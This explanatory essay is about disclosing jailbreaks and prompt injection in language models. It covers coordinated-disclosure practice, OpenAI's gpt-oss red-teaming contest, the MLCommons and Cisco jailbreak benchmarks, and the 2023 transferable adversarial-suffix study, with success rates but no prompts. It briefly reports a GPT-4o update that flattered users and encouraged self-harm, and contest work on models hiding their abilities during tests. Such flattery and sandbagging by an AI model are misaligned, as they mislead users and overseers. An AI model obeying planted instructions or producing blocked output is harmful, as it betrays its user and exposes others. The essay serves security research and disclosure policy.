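# Disclosing jailbreaks in open-weight models and investigating hosted AI systems from outside

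## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the disclosure rules of software security

A large language model is a program that continues text one token, or fragment, at a time, following patterns learned from its training text. Developers also train these models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a weapon, and many add filters around the model. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets the model to produce output those safeguards should block. Researchers inside and outside the companies search for jailbreaks so that developers can fix them, and anyone who finds one must decide whom to tell, when, and how much to publish.

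The standard practice in software security is to report a flaw privately to the product's maker, allow time for a fix, and then publish. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, developed over several decades. It applies only partly to language models, because several of its assumptions about flaws and fixes do not hold for them.

### Attackers and victims

If a school gives its pupils a tutoring program with orders to refuse requests for finished essays, a pupil who finds a phrasing that yields an essay has jailbroken it. The pupil is both user and attacker, and the school bears the harm. With dangerous requests, the harm can fall on strangers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. (Barton-Cooper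 manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.) They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests.

Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, such as a web page or email, that makes it act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, December 2025), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a hypothetical recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies. Here the user is the victim, because the recruiter asked for an honest score and got a false one. The damage grows with what the model can do. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of posts by the developer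 who named the attack in 2022, gives the example of an assistant that reads its owner's email and finds a stranger's instruction to forward the whole mailbox and then delete it.

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, classes it as one in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. The draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, that the industry consortium MLCommons quotes also defines jailbreaking as prompt injection in which the user supplies the input. Willison (2024) argues that the two are different, partly because people who dislike safety filters hear "jailbreak", conclude that the subject is censorship, and dismiss an attack that could send their password-reset emails to a thief. Separate definitions also suit a discussion of disclosure, since many companies accept reports of stolen data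 but reject reports of forbidden answers.

### What an outside tester can see

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. A hosted system is a model, together with the filters, hidden instructions and tools around it, that users can reach only through the provider's interface. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge and capabilities, and both differ greatly between the two cases. Someone with the weights can watch every step of the computation and repeat a test at will, while someone with an account on a hosted system sees only the questions and answers.

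Several layers may lie between the two:

- hidden instructions, often called a system prompt, which the provider places ahead of whatever the user types;
- safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and block or reroute some of them;
- routing, the software that picks which model answers, so that a suspicious request may go to a different model from an ordinary one;
- account monitoring, which looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations and can end in a ban.

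Providers describe these layers only in outline. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described overlapping guardrails, as well as rapid-response systems meant to identify and block attack campaigns. Willison, who reprinted the statement, saw an advantage in the rapid-response systems because a central service can watch its entire user base for a new attack. However, outside investigators can't tell from a refusal which layer produced it. If a request succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the cause might be a retrained model, a new classifier, different routing or chance.

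### Coordinated disclosure step by step

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes vulnerabilities as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Jailbreaks fit that description, but the procedure that follows the discovery of a vulnerability is harder to apply to them. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* sets out an ideal version of that procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

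1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or project that makes or maintains the product.
2. The vendor analyses the report, confirms that it is correct and quickly acknowledges it.
3. The vendor says when a fix will be ready, and both sides agree to publish on that day. Until then the flaw is under embargo: neither side makes it public.
4. The vendor prepares the fix. The finder may test it before release, and firms that build on the product may receive it early.
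5. On the agreed date the vendor publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and explains how to obtain the fix or limit the damage.
6. The finder publishes an account the same day and takes public credit for the discovery.

Bug bounties and safe harbours often accompany these steps. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. When a vendor has a record of threatening people who report flaws, the remaining options listed in CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* include anonymous publication and using a neutral go-between.

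The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has been that go-between since 1988. It takes reports from people who cannot reach a vendor or do not know how many vendors a flaw affects, and it steps in when finder and vendor disagree about severity. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the roles and principles of the process and the ways it goes wrong. By default, CERT/CC aims to publish 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor, whether or not the vendor replies, though it will negotiate the date and may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. It can decline a case for low severity or lack of staff. It makes the final decision about its own publications, but the finder owns the information and may release it at any time.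 Several groups now propose to extend this work to AI.

Each published flaw normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can identify it. Some vendors can assign their own numbers; otherwise CERT/CC can do it. The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, then adds details such as a severity score, usually on the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The basic score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or some action by the victim, and how badly it damages the secrecy, integrity or availability of data and systems. These criteria suit jailbreaks poorly, because a jailbreak may expose nobody's data and crash nothing. Its severity depends on capability gain, which is what it gives an attacker beyond what existing tools and models already provide.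 Anthropic and several partners have begun a separate severity scale for jailbreaks that yield help with cyberattacks.

### Deadlines, secrecy and full disclosure

An embargo customarily lasts at most 90 days. The best-known enforcer of this limit is Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. If the vendor releases a fix within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes at the deadline, though a vendor that commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline can get an extension for that period. The limit is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. By July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and had published 95 of them without a fix, so vendors had met the deadline, including any extension, in 95.5% of cases.

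The deadline is a compromise in an old dispute. Some vendors wanted nothing made public until they had released a fix, on a date they chose. Supporters of full disclosure wanted everything published immediately, whether or not a fix existed. One of the mailing lists that carried such reports was called Full Disclosure. An older version of CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* mentions it, along with the Bugtraq list, as a place for advisories.

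The case for the embargo is that an attacker can use a description of a flaw immediately, while an ordinary user can do very little with it without a patch. CERT/CC therefore warns that disclosing a flaw publicly without a remedy can give attackers an advantage until one is available.

However, Google Project Zero reports that Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months while some never came. Keeping flaws secret is harmful because attackers regularly find the same ones. Attackers also study each patch to learn what it repaired, so withholding details after a fix mostly keeps them from defenders. After Project Zero introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures on its own policy, but the improvement is plausible because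 a deadline that vendors cannot move leads them to prioritize the fix.

Google Project Zero also argues that publishing a flaw before it is fixed gives criminals little help. Its reports usually describe one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, and turning that flaw into a working attack takes skill and money. Anyone with both could have managed without the report. This argument depends on how much work separates a published description from a working attack.

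AI has recently prompted calls to shorten the 90-day disclosure period. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, from May 2026, relays the argument that much shorter periods are needed because whoever finds a flaw today is probably not the only one who knows about it. An article featured in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for faster repair, coordinated across governments and vendors. The 90-day rule has remained in use so far. The tracker in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists reports made to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027, 90 days later.

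### Where the assumptions fail for language models

When a vendor tries to reproduce a conventional software flaw, the result is usually clear. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same jailbreak can work on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, as scored by a stated person or model. If the rate is 1% and the attempts are independent, a single try will almost certainly fail, and a vendor who makes only one may reject the report. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in a hundred tries and about 95% in three hundred. Repairs are hard to verify for the same reason, because after three hundred failures in a row, a true rate of 1% is still just within the usual margin of error. Willison's remark that a 99% fix is not good enough in security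 rests on this arithmetic.

Small differences in wording also matter. Willison (2026) quotes research in which a change of style barely noticeable to a human reader cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. A vendor who tests a paraphrase of the reported input may therefore not be testing the same attack.

Fixes for prompt injection and jailbreaks are also less complete than fixes for conventional software flaws. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command, with a technique that permanently separates commands from data. David C argues that nothing comparable exists for prompt injection, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens with no boundary between them. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix it and advises limiting what the surrounding system can do. For jailbreaks, developers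 can retrain the model, which may disturb other behaviour, or add a filter, which may catch the reported wording but miss variants of it. According to the draft standard that MLCommons quotes, developers can reduce jailbreaks but cannot prevent them altogether.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each. According to Willison's summary, the attacks got past most of the defences in more than 90% of attempts, although the original reports gave near-zero success rates for the majority. Participants in a 500-person contest defeated all 12. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and point to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.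 Both views can be right, because a provider may block a particular class within days and still have no grounds for calling the model safe. But if an embargo lasts "until the fix", someone has to decide what counts as a fix.

Fixes can reach users faster in hosted systems than in ordinary software. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, points out that a software patch protects users only once they install it, and that it may first sit for months with a downstream manufacturer. The provider of a hosted model can add a new filter on its own servers, where it applies to every user at once. That would justify embargoes shorter than 90 days, at least for fixes that don't require retraining.

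The number of vendors affected, however, can be a reason for a longer deadline. An attack found on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, which is called transfer, so a report to one company can concern the others too. Google extended the disclosure deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that affected chips from several makers. But CERT/CC warns that every extra party and every extra week makes a leak more likely. With jailbreaks, the finder may not know which companies are affected, because finding out would mean trying the attack on each company's product, often against its terms of use. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an undated statement, describes a pilot in which AI companies tell one another of such risks, and says that nobody yet knows what best practice would be.

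Publishing a jailbreak is also more dangerous than publishing a software flaw. Project Zero can publish a technical description because most readers could not turn it into an attack. A jailbreak is often just text, so its description may be all an attacker needs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly before the developer has closed it, and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential even when researchers later describe their work in general terms. The case for full disclosure is therefore weaker for the exact wording, but it mostly still holds for disclosing that the flaw exists, which systems it affects, how often it works and how long the developer has known.

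The scheme does not work for released weights. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but it cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines and has no filters or account monitoring there. Owners of outdated software have good reason to update because they are the potential victims, but the person running an open-weight model may be the attacker, who will keep the old copy precisely because it is flawed. The developer cannot repair those copies during an embargo, so a 90-day wait protects the public only as long as nobody else finds the same jailbreak.

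## Publishing flaws in open-weight models: the gpt-oss challenge and the MLCommons benchmark

There is no fix to wait for when a model's weights are open, so someone who finds a flaw mainly has to decide how much to publish. OpenAI and MLCommons made nearly opposite choices. OpenAI offered prizes for new flaws in a model it had just released and required entrants to share their attack prompts. MLCommons ran known attacks against eight open-weight models and published the scores but not the prompts.

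### The gpt-oss release

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and the smaller one needs only 16 GB of memory, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The company had postponed the release indefinitely in July because of security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

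Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's staff tested what an attacker might do with it. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on biology and hacking data until it no longer refused, then measured its abilities. It did not reach the level that OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities classes as high. Three outside groups reviewed the method. OpenAI adds in the model card that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss-120b. These are the company's own results, but they matter for disclosure because, if they are right, a jailbreak of gpt-oss offered little capability gain in biology in August 2025.

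OpenAI could not take back gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the release with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the updated GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

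Within hours of the gpt-oss release, people posted claims that they had jailbroken the models. A longer test suggested that successes were rare. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago's XLab, attacked gpt-oss-20b for about 15 hours and judged it exceptionally robust against prompt-only jailbreaks. Both accounts can be true, because people may post the rare successes against a model that resists nearly every attempt.

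### The rules of the challenge

OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Challenge on the contest site Kaggle on the day of the release. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the challenge covered only the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The prize fund was $500,000. It was split into ten prizes of $50,000, according to a third-party copy of the contest page, Sculley, Marks and Howard's *Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

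Teams had three weeks, until 26 August, to submit up to five findings each. They could use any method, including inspecting the weights directly, as long as they did not retrain or alter the model. This rule excluded fine-tuning, the attack most specific to open weights. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious.

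The contest page lists nine themes, most of which concern the model's own conduct, such as deception, sabotage, unsafe use of tools, and hiding abilities during a test. None covers ordinary jailbreaks, in which a user extracts forbidden instructions, but the general description mentions "misuse potential", so they could have qualified.

A submission consisted of:

- a written account of the team's strategy, tools and threat analysis;
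- up to five data files, one for each finding, with the prompts and the model's outputs;
- optionally, a program that reproduced the findings, and any attack tools, preferably in a public repository under a permissive licence.

Teams kept the data files private until the deadline, as in an embargo, but the purpose was to stop them from copying each other. The time of each edit settled who had found a flaw first. Judging began on 27 August, the day after the deadline, so the rules as written allowed the public to see a finding as soon as the judges did. Coordinated disclosure, by contrast, gives the developer a head start.

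The scoring also favoured full publication, even of the most dangerous flaws. Judges gave each finding 0 to 10 points for each of severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. A catastrophic harm earned full marks for severity, and software that automatically demonstrated the flaw across variations earned full marks for reproducibility. The copied rules contain no confidential route for reporting a finding too dangerous to share. The choice of themes limited this danger in practice, since evidence that a model hides its abilities during tests would not help someone build a bomb.

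Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. A duplicate of a known flaw scored zero for novelty. Contestants therefore had little reason to check whether old jailbreaks still worked on gpt-oss-20b, although a company planning to use the model would also want to know that.

### What contestants found, and what OpenAI did with it

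*Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the Munich research centre MCML, reports that more than 5,900 people took part and teams sent in over 600 submissions. Each team was allowed five findings, so that could mean some 3,000 claimed flaws. The contest page names seven judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, and schedules 16 days for judging, or nearly 40 submissions a day. At that rate, the judges can hardly have tried to reproduce every report before accepting it, as a software vendor normally would.

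The public accounts describe types of weakness more often than they give success rates. The top-20 team that MCML congratulated studied safeguards that depend on a model reasoning about its rules before it answers, and reported systematic weaknesses in them. One of the ten prizes went to Holistic AI (2025), a company that worked with University College London, for comparing attacks on the model alone with attacks on an agent, a program in which the model uses tools and acts over several steps. Another contestant, writing on Ready Tensor, reported five flaws and concluded that the model resisted simple, direct requests but not indirect ones. The contestant, not the judges, rated all five flaws "high-severity".

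One contestant's experience shows that such findings can be unreliable. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes the closing workshop of October 2025, where fifteen teams presented their work. The judges gave ndurner an honourable mention for research on models that hide their abilities when they detect a test. In a separate summary, ndurner writes that results differed greatly between hosting companies and between runs, which made it hard to reach definite conclusions about gpt-oss. A chart in the submission also used the wrong baseline, which reversed the direction of an effect. ndurner found the error and announced a correction after the judging.

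ndurner also describes a project by Charles Ye and Jasmine C. whose attack on gpt-oss-20b worked on o4-mini too, a model that OpenAI offered only as a hosted product. The team's report included code. How often flaws in open weights reach hosted products is a separate question, but in this case the contest produced a public account of an attack on a system that OpenAI could still patch.

At the launch, OpenAI promised to publish a report on the challenge and an open evaluation data set based on validated findings. It is unclear whether it has published either. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that OpenAI released three weeks after the workshop. They label content according to a written policy, so a company running gpt-oss could use them as a filter. OpenAI credits feedback from the open-source community for their development, but that feedback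 may not have included the contest results. Without the promised report, outsiders know who received prizes and honourable mentions, but not which of the 600 submissions OpenAI confirmed. ndurner's chart shows that a submission recognised by the judges could still contain an incorrect result.

### How MLCommons tested eight models

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested how well popular open-weight models resist known jailbreaks, a question the challenge had neglected. They chose models by downloads in the previous month, with at most one from each company in each of two size classes. The three smaller models were Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger ones were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Google's Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

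The test began with 264 harmful requests, called seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, privacy violations and weapons of mass harm. To find them, the team ran about 12,000 prompts through twelve models. It kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, ranked them by how many models had answered safely, and had two people choose 24 from the top 75 for each hazard. This process selected requests that most models refuse but some do not, so the results do not show how often a model gives unsafe answers in ordinary use.

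The team gave each model every seed, both in its plain form and rewritten with known jailbreaks. It implemented twelve single-message attacks and analysed eleven, because its automated judge could not reliably assess answers to the twelfth.

Across all systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbroken versions. MLCommons expresses the difference as a resilience gap, the drop in the share of safe answers when the attacks are applied:

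resilience gap = safe-answer rate without attack − safe-answer rate under attack

= (100 − 11.08) − (100 − 18.65) = 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points

The gap varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones must average close to zero, so nearly all of the overall gap comes from the small models. The gap was 3.3 points for gpt-oss-120b and negative for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

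A negative gap is not necessarily good news. The model may have learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse immediately, but it may also have failed to understand the altered request, or the judge may have failed to understand the answer. Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell these explanations apart. They also warn against treating the change from an earlier version of the benchmark, which gave a gap of 19.8 points for text models, as progress, because that version used a different judge and different models, seeds and attacks. MLCommons tested 39 models for the earlier version, and all of them did worse under attack than on their ordinary safety rating.

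The largest increases came in hazards where models normally refuse most reliably. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. The starting figures represent only three and seven unsafe answers out of 192 plain answers per hazard (eight models times 24 seeds), so the direction of the change is clear but its exact size is uncertain.

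The judge, a set of language models, adds more uncertainty. The team tested it on 859 answers labelled by people. Nine reviewers labelled 40 of these answers and mostly agreed; a single person labelled the rest. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the judge would then flag at least 37.9% of any model's answers, even if all of them were safe, and the reported figure under attack was only 18.65%. The judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the published results.

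### What MLCommons withheld and why

MLCommons published the names of all eight systems, with an overall grade and a resilience gap for each. It also published the rates for each hazard and each broad category of attack, but only pooled across systems, together with its scoring rules and the judge's error rates. It withheld:

- the identity of the attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code that produced them;
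- the models, prompts and thresholds that make up the judge;
- each system's results for a particular hazard or category of attack.

MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. At least one author is affiliated with Google DeepMind, and Google made two of the eight models, so a review by someone outside the consortium would be more convincing.

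Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can recall published results. They therefore judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than its typical harm. For each hazard, they asked how severe, widespread and reversible that harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, whether attackers lacked information or physical materials, and how skilled the likely attackers were.

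This reasoning led to different plans for the two most sensitive hazards. Attacks with indiscriminate weapons can be catastrophic, and a lack of specialised knowledge stops most attackers, so MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than rates pooled over all systems. Material that sexually exploits children has no lawful use, but child-safety experts advised that results for each system would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future.

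It could not do so this time because of a further rule, proposed by a member organisation, that results this sensitive must come with margins of error. With 24 seeds per hazard, one unsafe answer changes a system's baseline rate by more than four percentage points. Even a system that answered all 24 safely could plausibly have a true rate of unsafe answers of up to about 12%. The judge returns only "violating" or "non-violating", with no measure of confidence, so a margin calculated from the number of answers would leave out the judge's mistakes. A false claim that a named model helps with child abuse could do serious damage, and MLCommons could not have withdrawn it once it had spread.

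The attack prompts stay secret partly to keep the benchmark's scores meaningful. If they were public, developers could train their models to refuse those exact prompts, and scores would improve while the models remained just as vulnerable to variants.

MLCommons gave the developers 14 days' notice. A developer could keep its model's name out of the results only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Two weeks is too short to retrain a large model, so the notice only gave developers time to prepare a response. MLCommons left hosted models out of this release, partly because their providers' terms may forbid such tests.

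### Cisco's test

Eleven months earlier, a security team at Cisco had published much of the detail that MLCommons later withheld. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley et al., 2025) tested eight open-weight models with 1,024 single prompts each and with automated conversations, typically of five to ten turns, in which an attacking model adapted to the answers. Success rates ranged from 6.35% to 21.97% for single prompts, and from 25.86% (Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT) to 92.78% (Mistral Large-2) for conversations. The team named every model and broke down the results by threat type and technique. Like MLCommons, it kept the prompts private.

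| | gpt-oss challenge | MLCommons v1.0 | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | gpt-oss-20b | Eight, all named | Eight, all named |
| Attack prompts | Private until the deadline | Withheld | Withheld |
| Each system's results by type of harm | Not a comparative test | Withheld | Published |
| Each system's results by type of attack | Not a comparative test | Withheld | Published |
| Judge's error rates | Human panel, none given | Published | None given |
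| Notice to developers | OpenAI ran the contest | 14 days | None mentioned |

The Cisco figures would not have met MLCommons' condition for detailed results. Chang and colleagues warn that their judge may have made errors in both directions, but they give no error rates or margins. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that also wrote the attacks. The researchers report 499 conversations across all models, but 96 harmful goals and five strategies make 480 for a single model, so 499 is probably the number per model. They describe conversations as two to ten times as effective as single prompts, but their table gives 1.7 to 8.5 times. They used Cisco's commercial testing product and recommend that companies buy the kind of protection Cisco sells.

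Still, the difference between 26% and 93% is far too large to be chance, and it could help a company choose between those two models. The reason for the difference is less certain. Chang and colleagues infer that Google put more effort into safety, but Gemma-3-1B-IT is also very small and may be unable to follow a long conversation.

Their result for gpt-oss-20b also limits what a buyer can conclude from the MLCommons figure. Single-prompt attacks on the model succeeded 6.35% of the time, in line with the robustness that Roe and colleagues observed, but the rate rose to 39.66% in conversations. MLCommons tested the larger gpt-oss-120b with single messages only, so the small gap it found is no evidence that the model would resist attacks in a longer exchange.

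### Who can act on a report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue for better reporting channels because companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. With open weights, the finder has several parties to consider, each of which can protect only some people.

The developer can improve its next model and publish corrected weights for those who want them. To do this well, it needs the exact prompts, because a paraphrased jailbreak may not work. Maple and colleagues would tell developers only in general terms how a safeguard failed, because a benchmark loses its value once developers have its prompts. A researcher who has found a single jailbreak has no benchmark to protect and should give the developer the full text.

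Hosting companies, which run open-weight models on their own servers for customers, can act fastest. They can filter requests, watch accounts for misuse and withdraw a model. MLCommons lost two of the ten models it had selected when Together AI, its host, changed its catalogue. OpenAI named fourteen launch platforms for gpt-oss, including Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS, so a finder can at least identify the main ones. The finder's report should specify the host and settings as well as the model, since ndurner got different results from different hosts. However, notifying every host raises the risk of a leak, and the hosts' filters do not cover people who run the model at home.

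Makers of derived models are harder to reach. Casper and colleagues write that models are modified and redistributed in chains that often cross national borders, and that researchers struggle to trace where a model has gone. Even well-intentioned fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a derived model may be more vulnerable than the original, and its makers should test it themselves. Other people have deliberately removed the safeguards from thousands of open-weight text models and would have no use for a report.

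The last group is the businesses, schools and individuals who run the model for ordinary purposes. They can choose another model, add a filter or limit what the system is allowed to do. No finder could contact each of them, so they learn of a flaw only if someone publishes it. This is the best reason to announce a flaw even when it will never be fixed.

### Whether to publish the attacks themselves

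Part of the argument for publishing prompts as well is that other researchers can then check the results. Many earlier benchmarks released theirs, and one of them, JailbreakBench, requires submissions to do so. Maple and colleagues built their test from published attacks, and in some cases could not reproduce the success rates in the original papers, partly because the papers defined success differently. Outsiders cannot check the MLCommons figures in the same way. Giving authorised reviewers access to the prompts would be a reasonable substitute, provided that MLCommons grants it to people with no stake in the results.

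Another argument for publishing is that a jailbreak prompt adds little capability, because anyone who wants forbidden answers from an open-weight model can download a version without safeguards. This is a good argument for many models that have been public for some time. It is weaker just after a release, before anyone has shared an altered version, and it would weaken further if developers found ways to make safeguards hard to remove. It also fails when the same prompt works on hosted models, as the attack by Ye and Jasmine C. did on o4-mini. A finder could test for this before publishing, but only by attacking those products too. Transluce, a research group, makes an exception for unpatchable models in its proposed disclosure rules.

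On balance, MLCommons was right to keep its prompts private, because the public gains little from their exact wording and they could not be withdrawn once published. Its case for withholding each system's results by hazard is mixed. For most hazards, accurate results would help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can download all eight models and try them, while a school or small business probably won't. The case is stronger for weapons, because a novice cannot judge whether a model's instructions are correct, and a ranking based on a careful assessment would make up for that lack of expertise.

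## When a jailbreak found on open weights works on a hosted model

A published jailbreak of an open-weight model can do much more harm if it also works on hosted systems, which are often more capable and depend on their safeguards. It is hard to predict whether a jailbreak will carry over. In the best-known test, from July 2023, jailbreaks developed on open weights succeeded with 86.6% of harmful requests to one commercial model and 2.1% of the same requests to another.

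### Five hosted models in 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for strings of text which, added to a harmful request, make a model answer it. The program needs a model's weights, so the team ran it on small open-weight models. They used two sizes of Vicuna for every string and added two sizes of Guanaco for one. The team developed each string on 25 harmful requests, then tested the finished strings on five hosted models with 388 requests not used in the search.

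| Hosted model | No attack | Better of two strings from Vicuna | String from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

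For the last column, the team tried up to four strings on each request, including one that combined the other three, and counted a success if any worked. Elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

The 2.1% for Claude 2 is eight successes in 388 requests. Anthropic would still want to know about those eight, since an attacker may need only one answer. But 336 successes, the count for GPT-3.5, would be a far more urgent problem for a provider.

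### Why the rates differed

Zou and colleagues' main explanation for why the attacks transferred is that some of the models were related. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image recognition had already shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its imitators than between models with separate origins.

This fits the last column better than the others. Compared with no attack, the better Vicuna string raised the rate by 32.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5, 26.5 on GPT-4 and 31.7 on PaLM-2, which came from a different company. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and lowered it slightly on GPT-4. The choice of source models clearly mattered, but not only because some of them had learned from ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues proposed a better test, which was to build similar imitations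 of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether the rates on the originals rose.

Part of the spread comes from the way the team measured success. It set the GPT and Claude models to give their most likely answer, so one answer per request was enough. It left PaLM-2 on its default settings, which vary the answer, collected eight answers to each request, and counted a success if at least one was harmful. The 36.1% in the table may therefore make PaLM-2 look much easier to jailbreak than it was. The success rate for a single answer could have been anywhere from about 5%, if every request was equally likely to succeed, to 36%, if some requests always succeeded and the rest never did.

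Filters may also have lowered the rates for Claude. Anthropic's chat website appeared to screen requests before they reached the model, and it sometimes returned no answer. The API, which other programs use to access the model, appeared to have no such filter. Someone testing a jailbreak on Claude 2 through the website could therefore have reached a different conclusion from someone testing the same jailbreak through the API.

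The newer models resisted better than the older ones from the same companies. Zou and colleagues warned against taking this as evidence that safety training was improving, because the strings came from an imitation of GPT-3.5, the older of OpenAI's two models. The rates also understate what a person could do with extra effort. When one member of the team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, nearly all of them succeeded.

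### Whom the team told and what it released

Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Their disclosure statement doesn't give the date of the notice or the length of any embargo. They expected the examples in the paper to stop working on the hosted models, but doubted that the companies could solve the underlying problem.

The researchers released the method, the code and AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests they used. They printed only fragments of the jailbreak strings and cut the dangerous passages from one set of sample answers, but an appendix contained complete transcripts of others.

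Withholding the strings offered little protection once the code was public, because anyone with suitable hardware could generate new ones. Blocking every string in the report would not have stopped those new strings. The advance notice was therefore useful mainly as a warning about the method, which gave the companies time to consider defences against the whole class of attack.

Zou and colleagues argued that the release gave people little new capability because the technique was simple, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks widely. That was a fair argument in 2023, when the models could do little that a determined person with a search engine could not. The team expected the risks to grow as models began to act on their own, so its decision is not a precedent for releasing a similar program today. But the release had the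 clear benefit of letting other researchers check the claim that the strings were universal and transferable, and within nine months one group had found serious exceptions.

### Attacks that failed to transfer

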